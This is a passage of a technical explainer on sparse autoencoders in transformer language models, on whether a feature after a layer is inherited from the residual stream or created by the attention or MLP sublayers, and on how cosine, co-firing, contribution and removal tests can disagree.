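# Origins of sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream and in attention and MLP sublayers

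## What is a feature, and when does it count as inherited or created?

Transformer language models, the networks behind current chatbots, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer updates this vector by adding the output of an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. The model uses the final vector to predict the next token.

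People can't directly interpret a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small auxiliary networks that rewrite such a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. Many features track something a person can recognise. For example, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) lists labels for features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. According to these labels, one feature after layer 3 responds to terms about gravity, and another after layer 21 responds to references to quantum theory.

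When the quantum feature is active after layer 21, it may already have been in the stream after layer 20. Attention in layer 21 may also have brought it from an earlier word, or the MLP in layer 21 may have computed it, and these origins can mix. The difference matters when tracing how a model arrives at an output, because we learn little about what a layer does from a feature that only passes through it.

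### A layer as a sum

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth it equals the token's embedding (the vector with which the model first represents that token) plus everything the layers so far have added. For one layer L at one token this gives

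r_L = r_(L−1) + a + m

where r_(L−1) is the stream before the layer, a is the attention output, m is the MLP output and r_L is the stream after the layer.

The two sublayers do not work side by side. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer in two steps:

r_mid = r_(L−1) + a

r_L = r_mid + m, with m = MLP(r_mid)

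The attention sublayer runs first. Its heads, which are parallel units, read the streams of the current token and every earlier one, weight them, and write a transformed mixture to the current token. The MLP then reads r_mid, which already contains the attention output a. It multiplies r_mid by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get m. Laptev and colleagues describe both sublayers as reading r_(L−1). This simplification doesn't change the sum, but it leaves out attention's effect on the MLP. If something attention writes activates the MLP, part of m exists only because of a, and inspecting the three terms of the sum won't show this.

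Most current models normalise the stream, rescaling it to a standard size, before using it as input to each sublayer. Gemma 2 also rescales each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. The equation is exact if a and m stand for the vectors the model adds after any rescaling.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer writes stays there until another cancels it by writing the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Certain MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, which would erase what they detect. Still, content persists by default, so we should expect much of what is in r_L to have been in r_(L−1). *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) supports this expectation by noting that a single sublayer's output is typically small in size relative to the whole stream.

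### How a sparse autoencoder defines a feature

The individual numbers in the stream rarely correspond to single concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model represents many more concepts than its stream has dimensions, gives each a direction instead of a coordinate, and gets away with it because only a few concepts are active at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from examples of the vectors. It has an encoder, which turns a vector x into a list of activations f(x), and a decoder, which turns the activations back into an approximation of x:

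f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and σ is a rule that sets most entries to zero. The list f(x) is much longer than x. Some versions subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which is harmless because one can fold the subtraction into b_enc after training.

For a single feature i, the encoder computes a score

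p_i(x) = e_i · x + b_i

where e_i is the feature's row of W_enc and b_i its offset. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, call this the pre-activation. If the score survives the rule σ, the feature is active, or fires, and the decoder adds the feature's own direction d_i (a column of W_dec) to the reconstruction, in proportion to the activation. So every feature has two directions, one that detects it and one that represents it. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, distinguish accordingly between an encoder view of features, which concerns the inputs that activate them, and a decoder view, which concerns their geometry. In the large public dictionaries the two directions start out aligned and training is free to pull them apart. Some methods of tracing a feature's origin use d_i and others use e_i, which is one reason their results can differ.

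Most of the literature uses "feature" both for the entries an SAE learns and for the concepts that the model itself supposedly represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned entries "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts. The looser usage is convenient and has stuck, but a learned entry is a product of training an SAE, and a different SAE trained on the same vectors may decompose them differently.

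Three rules for σ are in common use. Take four features with pre-activations 2.6, 1.7, 0.4 and −0.3. ReLU, the oldest, sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest, so three of the four fire. TopK keeps only the k highest scores; with k = 1, only the feature at 2.6 fires. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought TopK to language models as a way to fix the number of active features directly. JumpReLU gives each feature a positive threshold θ:

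JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

If every threshold is 0.5, the features at 2.6 and 1.7 fire and keep their full values, because the rule does not subtract the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate the rule with a feature whose score is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. ReLU lets the low positive scores through as false positives. Lowering the offset b_i would remove them, but it would also understate every genuine activation. A threshold avoids this because it determines whether a feature is active without changing the estimate of its strength.

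The choice between TopK and JumpReLU matters for judging a feature's origin. Under TopK, a feature can become inactive on a token even though its own score has not changed, because k other features scored higher. To avoid this, He and colleagues trained with TopK and then switched to JumpReLU, which applies a fixed threshold so that whether each feature fires depends only on its own score. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also switches after training. Its variant of TopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, averaging k per vector, and at inference it uses a fixed threshold estimated from the training statistics.

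Training an SAE means balancing two goals. The reconstruction x̂ should be close to x, and few features should be active. With ReLU and JumpReLU the training loss adds the two concerns together:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty on the activations)

The original ReLU version penalises the sum of the activations, which also shrinks them. JumpReLU penalises the number of active features. TopK needs no penalty because k fixes that number directly. An SAE's L0 is the average number of active features per token, and its reconstruction error is x − x̂, the part of the vector it fails to reproduce. A lower L0 usually means a larger error.

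The reconstruction error matters even in very large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and substituted its reconstructions for the model's own vectors. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Lieberum and colleagues found that such substitution does more damage in the residual stream than at a sublayer's output, although the SAEs at the different sites miss a similar fraction of the variance. They conjecture that even a small error in the stream affects all later processing, while a large error in one sublayer's output adds only a small error to the stream.

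A good score on L0 and reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are the right ones. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct perfectly and explain nothing, since it would have a separate entry for every vector. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether features distinguish word senses. They gave GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI, pairs of sentences containing the same word, such as "space", and checked whether the strongest feature on that word was the same when the sense was the same and different when the sense changed. Plain ReLU SAEs did best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, the reverse of what the usual trade-off would suggest. SAEs trained on attention outputs also separated the senses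 better than those trained on the residual stream or on MLP outputs. The features available for comparison at two sites therefore depend partly on how the two SAEs were trained.

### Where researchers train them

Researchers usually train SAEs at three sites in each layer: the residual stream after the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. These correspond to r_L, a and m in the layer equation, and the previous layer's residual SAE covers r_(L−1). Training a full set of SAEs at all of these sites takes a lot of resources. Lieberum and colleagues report that storing Gemma 2 9B's activations over 8 billion tokens takes about 100 tebibytes for a single site and layer. Work on feature origins therefore relies on a few public suites of SAEs.

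| Suite | Model | Residual stream | Attention | MLP output | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| res-jb | GPT-2 small | before each of 12 layers | no | no | no |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; a few layers of 27B | after every layer (2B, 9B) | every layer, before the output matrix (2B, 9B) | every layer (2B, 9B) | 2B only |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | after each of 32 layers | every layer | every layer | every layer |
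| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | after every layer | every layer, before the output matrix | every layer | every layer |

The smallest of them is Joseph Bloom's res-jb. Its model card, jbloom's *GPT2 Small SAEs*, lists 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each, trained on 300 million tokens of text, for a residual stream of 768 numbers. Each SAE reads the stream just before the layer with the same number, according to *0-RES-JB*, a page on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. This numbering is easy to confuse with Gemma Scope's, since SAE 8 in res-jb and SAE 7 in Gemma Scope's residual series both read the stream just after layer 7 in their respective models. Res-jb can show that a feature is new after a layer, but it has no dictionaries for the attention or MLP sublayers, so it provides no features from their outputs to match the new one with.

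Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, and over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Its attention dictionaries describe the joined outputs of the heads before the sublayer's final matrix multiplication and rescaling, not a itself. In Gemma 2 2B those vectors have 2,048 numbers and the stream has 2,304, so their directions cannot be compared directly. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained their own attention SAEs on the output just before the model adds it to the stream. Gemma Scope's MLP dictionaries do not have this problem, because they describe the output after the rescaling. Llama Scope, with 256 SAEs in two sizes, takes the output of each attention sublayer as its attention site.

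Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December. It keeps the original Gemma Scope's three sites, including the early attention site, and adds transcoders throughout. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce its own input. Each transcoder feature therefore links something the encoder detects in the stream before the MLP acts to what the decoder adds to the predicted output. An SAE on m can show what the MLP wrote, but not, by itself, what in the stream caused that output.

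In all of these suites, the standard SAEs are trained separately, so feature 500 after layer 6 has no relation to feature 500 after layer 7. If a concept persists from one layer to the next, nothing in the training links the two features that represent it. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* describes this as an obstacle to following information through a model, and presents a single SAE trained on the residual streams of all layers at once. With standard SAEs, any claim that a feature "was already there" depends on a judgement that two separately learned features are the same.

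### What "inherited" and "created" mean

The target is a feature that is active on some token after layer L. A predecessor is any feature proposed as its source, either in the earlier residual stream or in a sublayer's output. The target is inherited if it was already in the stream before the layer. It is created if the stream lacked it and one of the layer's sublayers wrote it. It is reworked if it was already present and a sublayer also strengthened or altered it. Laptev and colleagues call roughly the same cases "translated", "newborn" and "processed", and they also allow for features with no good match at any of the sites.

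A layer creates a feature when it combines information already in the stream into a single new direction. It can't add new information, because everything in the stream is a function of the tokens and a layer can only compute from what earlier layers left. For example, suppose the stream on the word "python" carries one direction for the word itself and another for a passage about zoos. An MLP could combine the two and write a third direction for the snake, which later sublayers and the SAE can pick out with one dot product.

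The definitions also apply to each token separately. Attention may copy a feature from an earlier token to one where it was absent before the layer. The feature then counts as created at the receiving token, even if it had been in the earlier token's residual stream for ten layers.

A deeper difficulty is that a feature can be partly present, since a model may build its direction gradually, with several layers each adding a little. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls this cross-layer superposition, in which a single feature is spread over entries in several layers. It warns that separate SAEs for each layer can then give an incomplete picture. There may be no single layer that creates such a feature, only a layer at which its signal first crosses some SAE's threshold.

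### Four tests that can disagree

Researchers who write that a feature "came from" a source X (the residual stream, the attention sublayer or the MLP) may be referring to any of four observations.

The direction test checks whether the dictionary at X contains a feature whose decoder direction is similar to the target's. The usual measure is the decoder cosine, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The test takes little compute because it uses only the SAEs' weights and needs no text. However, it compares dictionaries in general and doesn't show whether a matching feature is active on a given token. For example, the earlier stream's dictionary may have a feature for quantum theory that does not fire on the word where the target fires.

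The co-firing test also checks whether the similar feature at X is active on the same token as the target. Laptev and colleagues used it to check their direction scores, sorting each active target by which of its best matches were active with it. A positive result shows that the supposed source was available, but not that the target depended on it.

The contribution test asks how much of the target's pre-activation X supplies. Since the encoder's score is a dot product, it splits along the layer equation:

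p(r_L) = e · r_(L−1) + e · a + e · m + b

Here e and b belong to the target. The split needs no second dictionary, and the SAE's reconstruction error does not affect it, because the encoder takes the model's actual vector as input, not the reconstruction. The split is exact for SAEs that apply fixed weights to the raw stream, as Gemma Scope's and Llama Scope's do after training. Gao and colleagues subtract each vector's mean and scale the result to unit length before encoding, so for their SAEs one has to apply the same adjustment to every part, using the length of the whole vector.

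The removal test is an intervention in which one takes X out of the computation and checks whether the target stops firing. One can remove a whole sublayer's output or a single predecessor. To remove a single predecessor, Laptev and colleagues subtract its decoder direction, multiplied by its activation, from the vector at X, then check whether the target is still active at the end of the layer.

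These tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. The target has a threshold of 2.0 and an offset b of zero. On one token, the earlier stream contributes 1.5 to its score, attention 0.2 and the MLP 0.9. The total exceeds the threshold, so the target fires at 2.6. The dictionary for the earlier stream contains a feature with nearly the same encoder and decoder directions as the target, but a threshold of 1.2. This earlier feature scored about 1.5 before the layer, so it had already fired.

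The direction test finds a source for the target in the earlier stream, and the co-firing test shows that this source was active, so both suggest an inherited feature. The contribution test mostly supports this, since the stream supplies 1.5 of the 2.6, or 58 percent, compared with 35 percent from the MLP and 8 percent from attention (how best to divide the 2.6 is a separate question). But when the MLP output is removed, the score drops to 1.7 and the target stops firing. A researcher who ran only this last experiment could reasonably report that the MLP had created the feature.

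Removing only the attention output lowers the score to 2.4, and the target still fires. Removing the earlier stream's contribution leaves 1.1, and the target no longer fires. The stream and the MLP are therefore both necessary on this token. "Reworked" is the best of the three labels because the direction was present before the layer and the MLP strengthened it. Supporting that label takes more than one test, since removing the MLP can't show that the direction was already present, and the earlier feature's co-firing can't show that the MLP was needed.

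Much of the conflict comes from the difference between the two thresholds. If the earlier dictionary's feature had the same encoder direction, offset and threshold as the target, it would fire before the layer exactly when the target could fire on the stream's contribution alone. The co-firing test would then be equivalent to removing both sublayers at once. With a threshold of 2.0 in both dictionaries, the earlier feature scores 1.5 and does not fire, so the target appears to be created at layer L. This result comes from changing only the SAE on the earlier stream, while the language model stays the same.

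The activation rule can matter in the same way. If the SAE after the layer used TopK with k = 50, the target's 2.6 would be set to zero on any token where 50 other features scored higher. A removal experiment could then turn a target off or on by changing the scores of other features.

The figure of 2.4 for removing attention assumed that the MLP output stayed the same. But the MLP comes after attention, so in a real run it would read a stream without a and might respond differently. If its contribution fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the total would be 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, and the target would not activate. Attention would then be as necessary as the MLP, even though its direct contribution is only 0.2. The contribution test cannot detect this kind of dependence, and a removal test detects it only if the experimenter lets the MLP recompute its output.

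In some cases, all four tests agree. If the stream had contributed 2.5 and the two sublayers almost nothing, all four would indicate inheritance. If the stream had contributed 0.1 and the MLP 2.5, and only the MLP's dictionary had held an active match, they would all indicate creation by the MLP. The ambiguous cases are in between, where the stream's contribution is large enough to activate a feature in the earlier dictionary but too small to push the target over its own threshold.

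## Can a feature's origin be read from the autoencoders' weights?

The direction test uses only the SAEs' weights, so it can cover a whole dictionary, including features that fire too rarely to appear in a sample of text. The hard part is interpreting a similarity between two directions.

### Pairing features one to one

An early method of this kind is SAE Match, from *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024). It pairs the features of two layers' residual dictionaries, on the assumption that both contain largely the same features in a different order. The best pairing is the permutation π (a reordering) that minimises

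Σ_i ‖d_i − d′_π(i)‖²

where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i in the earlier dictionary and d′_π(i) is that of its partner in the later one. When all directions have length 1, each squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so the pairing with the smallest total error is also the one with the highest total cosine. Balagansky and colleagues usually included the encoder weights and offsets in the sum as well. In a test on layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2, decoders alone did about as well as everything together, and encoders alone did badly.

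Unit-length directions leave out scale. The residual stream's vectors get longer from layer to layer, and the JumpReLU thresholds θ grow with them. SAE Match therefore "folds" each feature's threshold into its weights:

e_i → e_i / θ_i,  b_i → b_i / θ_i,  d_i → θ_i d_i,  θ_i → 1

Before folding, a feature with a threshold of 2.0 and a score of 2.6 adds 2.6 d_i to the reconstruction. After folding, its score is 1.3, which exceeds the new threshold of 1, and it adds 1.3 × 2.0 d_i, the same amount. Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged but gives the decoder vector a length of θ_i, the size of the smallest contribution the feature can make. The matching then maximises the sum of θ_i θ′_π(i) × cosine, which gives more weight to features with high thresholds.

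To check the pairs, Balagansky and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether the Neuronpedia labels of matched features in Gemma 2 meant the same thing. Folding improved the results, but almost no matches had the same meaning in the early layers, and such matches became more common only after layer 10. The probability that paired features fired together followed a similar pattern but didn't drop to zero. From layer 10 onward, the pairing could replace a layer with little loss in the model's accuracy at predicting text. This was done by encoding the stream, reordering the activations, and decoding them with the next layer's dictionary.

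Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the failures in early layers on uneven sparsity. The dictionaries they used for layers 0 to 5 have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68. If one dictionary uses twice as many features per token as the next, no one-to-one pairing can match them all. Choosing dictionaries with more even L0 values did improve the reconstructions. But L0 stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, and good matches were still rare between layers 5 and 10, so uneven sparsity can be only part of the reason. Features in early layers may also respond to several unrelated things, which would make their labels poor evidence of what they represent.

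The one-to-one rule itself can misidentify a feature's origin. Suppose the earlier dictionary has features for science and cooking, and the later one has features for physics and chemistry. Physics has a cosine of 0.8 with science, chemistry has 0.7 with science, and both have 0.1 with cooking. The best total pairs physics with science and chemistry with cooking, so chemistry appears to have no source, although it closely resembles the science feature. The rule also gives a partner to every feature that has no source in the earlier dictionary.

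How much the matching method matters depends on the dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs trained on the same vectors from different random starts. Average cosine similarity was only slightly higher when each feature could take its best match freely than when features were paired one to one. The features that gained were those whose best match already had a partner. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that encoder-based and decoder-based pairings can agree on a partner even when the cosine similarities are only moderate. It is therefore weak evidence that two features are the same if one is merely the best available match for the other.

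### Three scores for one target

Laptev and colleagues, two of whom had worked on SAE Match, dropped the one-to-one rule and added the sublayers. They take a target feature after layer L, with decoder direction f, and search three dictionaries: the residual stream before the layer (R), the MLP output (M) and the attention output (A). The score for each is the highest cosine found there:

s(P) = max over k of cos(f, d_k^(P)), for P = R, M or A

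Several targets may have the same best match. The combination of scores suggests an origin:

| s(R) | s(M) and s(A) | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | both low | inherited |
| high | at least one high | reworked |
| low | at least one high | created by that sublayer |
| low | both low | not explained by single matches |

Laptev and colleagues set "high" and "low" separately for each layer. They present their readings of the patterns as likely, but each pattern could arise in other ways. A high s(R) with a high s(M) might mean that the MLP strengthens the feature on some tokens and leaves it unchanged on others. The last pattern might mean that a layer assembled the target from many parts. If a direction is an equal mixture of n perpendicular directions, its cosine with each of them is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two parts, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. The scores also ignore negative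 cosines because they use the maximum, so they miss MLP features that point opposite to the target and would tend to erase it.

The search runs backward, from the later feature to its possible sources, because the goal is to find where a given feature came from. A forward search would match each earlier feature to its closest successor. It could miss a feature that the layer had just created, because that feature might not be the closest successor of any earlier one.

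Repeating the backward step gives what Laptev and colleagues call a flow graph. The target's best match in the earlier stream becomes the new target, which is scored against the three dictionaries one layer down, and so on to layer 0. At each layer the graph can also include the best matches from the sublayers. The steps must be short because directions change too much to compare directly across many layers, but small changes can add up over many steps. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, so if four such links all turned the same way, the last direction could have no similarity to the first.

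Laptev and colleagues also compared their matching with the permutation approach on Gemma 2 2B. They used each method to transfer activations from the dictionary after layer 14 to the one after layer 15, decoded the result, and measured how much of the variance in the real stream it explained. Taking the highest cosine worked best. Folding helped rescale the transferred activations but made almost no difference to which features the permutation paired, which is less favourable to folding than the earlier label comparisons. The test covered one pair of layers, and explained variance measures the whole mapping, so the result is weak evidence about any single match.

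### A particle-physics feature traced backward

The main worked example starts from a feature after layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature's label refers to particle physics and the parameters of the standard model. The path back from it passes through 7/res/16335 (layer, site and index), whose label is about technical terms in particle-physics measurements.

This feature's best match in the MLP output is 7/mlp/6110, with s(M) = 0.82. Its best match in the stream after layer 6 is 6/res/2452, with s(R) = 0.30. A low s(R) and a high s(M) fit the pattern for a created feature, but Laptev and colleagues class it as reworked, based on the features' labels. The layer 6 feature already concerns experiments to detect dark matter, and the MLP feature concerns datasets and classification, so the MLP seems to have added measurement and data to an existing physics theme.

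The scores alone don't support that explanation, though it is plausible. The closest match by far is a feature whose label doesn't mention physics, while the match that continues the physics theme has a cosine of only 0.30. The MLP wrote most of this direction if we trust the geometry, but modified an existing one if we trust the labels. Both could be partly right, since an automatically written label may miss much of what a feature responds to.

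A second case, at layer 17, is more convincing. Feature 17/res/8130 responds to terms about gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces. It has s(R) = 0.48 with an earlier feature for particle-physics experiments and s(M) = 0.79 with an MLP feature for gauge theories. The labels and directions both suggest that the MLP made an existing physics feature more theoretical. From just after layer 7 to layer 16, s(R) is high and s(M) is low, as one would expect of a feature that mostly passes through these layers unchanged.

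Taking the maximum always selects some feature, even when none is a good match. At layer 0, the supposed ancestor of the particle-physics feature is 0/res/14403, whose label concerns neglect or care in family relationships. To avoid weak links in their experiments on activating themes in generated text, Laptev and colleagues cut graphs wherever s(R) fell below 0.5 and dropped sublayer matches below 0.15. The published physics graph instead keeps the whole path and drops only MLP matches below 0.25. A cut-off of 0.5 would break the path at layers 17 and 7, where the most interesting changes occur.

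Some graphs seem to contain information that the target feature's label lacks. Other researchers had noticed that strongly boosting a layer 12 feature for London made the model write about fashion and design. When Laptev and colleagues traced that feature backward, they found features related to fashion in the first half of the path. This is only one case, and they already knew about the fashion and design result when they interpreted the graph.

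### What counts as a high cosine?

Whether 0.30 is low depends on the value expected by chance. The cosine between two independent random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems, uses the same baseline and gives a standard deviation of 0.036 for 768 dimensions. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or 0.021.

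But s(R) is the highest of many cosines, one for each of the F features in the dictionary. Treating each cosine as normally distributed, the probability that a given one exceeds t is roughly exp(−d t²/2). The expected number above t is F times that. The chance maximum lies near the point where this number falls to one:

F × exp(−d t²/2) = 1, so t = √(2 ln F / d)

This is about 0.09 for 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions and about 0.16 for 33,024 features in 768 dimensions. The second case corresponds to the dictionaries that Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained for *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, using Pythia-160M, a small open model. The approximation is slightly too high.

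The chance level depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the size of the dictionary. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) cites a related result that the largest accidental similarity among n random vectors in d dimensions approaches zero as the ratio of log n to d does. With a million features instead of 16,384, the chance level in Gemma 2 2B would rise only from 0.09 to 0.11.

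By this standard, 0.30 is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is more than 14 standard deviations above zero, and the best match among 16,384 random targets would reach only about 0.13. The 0.15 cut-off for sublayer matches is barely above that.

Unrelated features in real dictionaries can have higher cosines than the formula predicts, because the dictionaries aren't random. SAEs learn directions from vectors that vary much more along some dimensions than others, so the learned directions are concentrated in part of the space. If they were spread evenly over only 216 of the 2,304 dimensions, the chance maximum would be 0.30. Features may also share a common component. Cho, Wu and colleagues measured the average cosine between features in the first GPT-2 small dictionary in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026). It was 0.103 among features that respond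 to a single word and 0.022 among the rest, while random directions would average zero. A score above the random level therefore shows that two dictionaries share some structure, but not necessarily that two features share a meaning.

Researchers also need a cosine above which to call two features the same. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 0.7 when comparing SAEs trained from different random starts, and Droste and colleagues report results at both 0.4 and 0.7. These thresholds are conventions, and they don't carry over well from one suite to another because dictionary size, sparsity and training time all affect the scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that in experiments with different random starts on Pythia-160M, average cosines fell as dictionaries grew or used more active features, and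 rose with longer training. The layer 7 and layer 17 examples both fall in the wide range between chance and 0.7, where the cosine alone doesn't show whether two features are the same.

### How well directions persist

Single-token features make a useful test because their meaning is fairly clear. Cho and colleagues define them as features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" in different capitalisations. They identified these features by how sharply the top token's activation stood out and how many of the 20 strongest activations came from that word. They found 364 in GPT-2 small, 331 of them in the first dictionary. This concentration is expected, because that dictionary reads the stream before any layer has acted, when it contains only the token's embedding and its position.

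Cho and colleagues compared each feature's similarity across layers with the similarity of random pairs of vectors, and expressed the difference in standard deviations, as a Z-score. From the first dictionary to the second, the average Z-score was 10.7 for single-token features and 4.0 for other features, which respond to many tokens, so single-token features kept their directions better.

The lower average, 4.0, is hard to interpret. If each feature was scored by its best match among 24,576 candidates, 4.0 would be no better than chance, because the highest of that many random draws lies about four standard deviations above the mean. The two groups would still differ, but the features in the lower group might not be persisting at all.

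Cho and colleagues also tested whether features with similar directions had similar meanings, by comparing the wording of their Neuronpedia explanations. Pairs with a Z-score above 50 had an average explanation similarity of 0.682, against 0.157 for pairs below 5. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. The comparison groups pairs by how strongly they persist, not by whether they are single-token features, although most of the strongest pairs were single-token features for names such as "Cruz" and "Scott". The result supports using cosines for pairs at the extremes but doesn't cover those in between. The Z-scores can't be converted to cosines with the 1/√d rule, because under that rule even identical directions in 768 dimensions would score only about 28. The random pairs must have varied less than the rule predicts.

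The share of features with any close match changes sharply with depth. With a cosine cut-off of 0.3, 86.8 percent of features in GPT-2 small's first dictionary had no close match in the second, and the figure fell to 16 percent at the next step. In Gemma 2 2B it was 82.8 percent, then 51.9 percent, and under 5 percent in later layers. SAE Match found few matches with the same meaning in Gemma 2 before layer 10, but it used a stricter test, which requires similar labels and allows each feature only one partner. Many features can pass the cosine test and fail the stricter one, as 7/res/16335 might.

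Decoder matching does not find high persistence in every transformer. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied it to a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 2 to 3 percent of features at any layer matched one in the adjacent layer, and no feature from layer 0 persisted past layer 11.

### What decoder directions leave out

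Comparing directions makes sense only if both dictionaries describe vectors in the same space. Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries describe vectors from before the sublayer's output matrix, so their directions aren't in the residual stream's space. Multiplying their decoder directions by the output matrix, and then by the fixed weights of the normalisation that follows, would bring them into that space. Laptev and colleagues used their own attention SAEs instead, so their s(A) values depend on the quality of those SAEs.

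Vectors of the same length may still use their dimensions differently. Successive layers can gradually change the direction that represents a concept by writing a new version and cancelling the old one. A low s(R) might then reflect a shift in the model's coding rather than a new concept. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* tested the tuned lens, a learned transformation that maps each layer's stream into the final layer's coordinates, as a correction for this drift. The correction did not obviously make many more features active across several layers, as it should have if drift were the main reason that features seemed confined to single layers. The same study found that the streams of adjacent layers resemble each other more in larger models, so drift may also be less of a problem there.

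The decoder direction that represents a feature can also differ from the encoder direction that detects it. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), the cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder directions averages about 0.8 in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, falls to about 0.55 in early layers, and is lower still in Llama Scope. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so if two features have identical decoder directions, their encoders can be up to 74 degrees apart, a cosine of only 0.28. At 0.55, the encoders can be more than 90 degrees apart. Two features with identical decoder directions can therefore fire on quite different tokens.

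In an extreme case, described in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a TopK SAE can learn a correct decoder direction for a feature that hardly ever fires, because the encoder's score for it is almost never in the top k. Such a feature would give a high s(R) without being active in the stream on the tokens where the target fires. The opposite error is also possible. Droste and colleagues found that removing an MLP feature with a low decoder cosine can still strongly change the target.

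## Which possible sources are active when a feature fires?

Similar decoder directions show that a feature has a possible source in another dictionary, but not that the source was active when the feature fired. Checking that requires running the model on text. Laptev and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, July 2025) checked it for every feature that was active on a sample of tokens. Their study gives the most direct published estimate of how often features come from the earlier residual stream, the MLP or attention.

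### Sorting activations into eight groups

Laptev and colleagues start with a feature that is active after some layer on a particular token. They find its best match by decoder cosine similarity in each of three dictionaries, which describe the residual stream before the layer (RES), the MLP output (MLP) and the attention output (ATT). They then check which matches are active on the same token. Each match is either active or silent, so there are eight possible combinations.

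| Active matches | Group | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| stream only | From RES | inherited |
| MLP only | From MLP | created |
| attention only | From ATT | created |
| MLP and attention | From MLP & ATT | created |
| stream and MLP | From RES & MLP | reworked |
| stream and attention | From RES & ATT | reworked |
| all three | From RES & MLP & ATT | reworked |
| none | From nowhere | unexplained |

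The last column gives what Laptev and colleagues suspect each group mostly contains.

The best matches for the gauge-boson feature 17/res/8130 are 16/res/10649 in the earlier stream and 17/mlp/8454 in the MLP output. If both are active on a word where the feature fires, and the attention match is inactive, the case counts as "From RES & MLP". If only the MLP match is active on another word, that case counts as "From MLP". A group therefore describes one activation of a feature, and the same feature can change groups from token to token. A match counts whenever it is active, however low its cosine similarity and however weak its activation.

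The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B, with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features for the residual stream and the MLP outputs. For attention, Laptev and colleagues trained their own SAEs, following Gemma Scope's training procedure. Neuronpedia had no labels for these features, so nobody could use labels to check whether the attention matches made sense.

Laptev and colleagues drew 250 random texts from each of four datasets: FineWeb (general web pages), TinyStories (short synthetic stories), AutoMathText (mathematical writing) and a collection of Python code from GitHub. From each text they took 5 random tokens, excluding the special marker at the start, for a total of 5,000 tokens. They classified every active feature at each of the model's 26 layers. These dictionaries typically have about 70 active features per vector, which would give roughly nine million classified activations.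 The shares describe activations rather than entries in the dictionary, because a feature that fires on half of all tokens is counted thousands of times and a rare one may not be counted at all.

### The shares in Gemma 2 2B

"From nowhere" was the largest of the eight groups, and groups with an active attention match were rare. Laptev and colleagues published the shares in charts rather than a table, and they draw conclusions more about the order of the groups and the trends across layers than about exact percentages.

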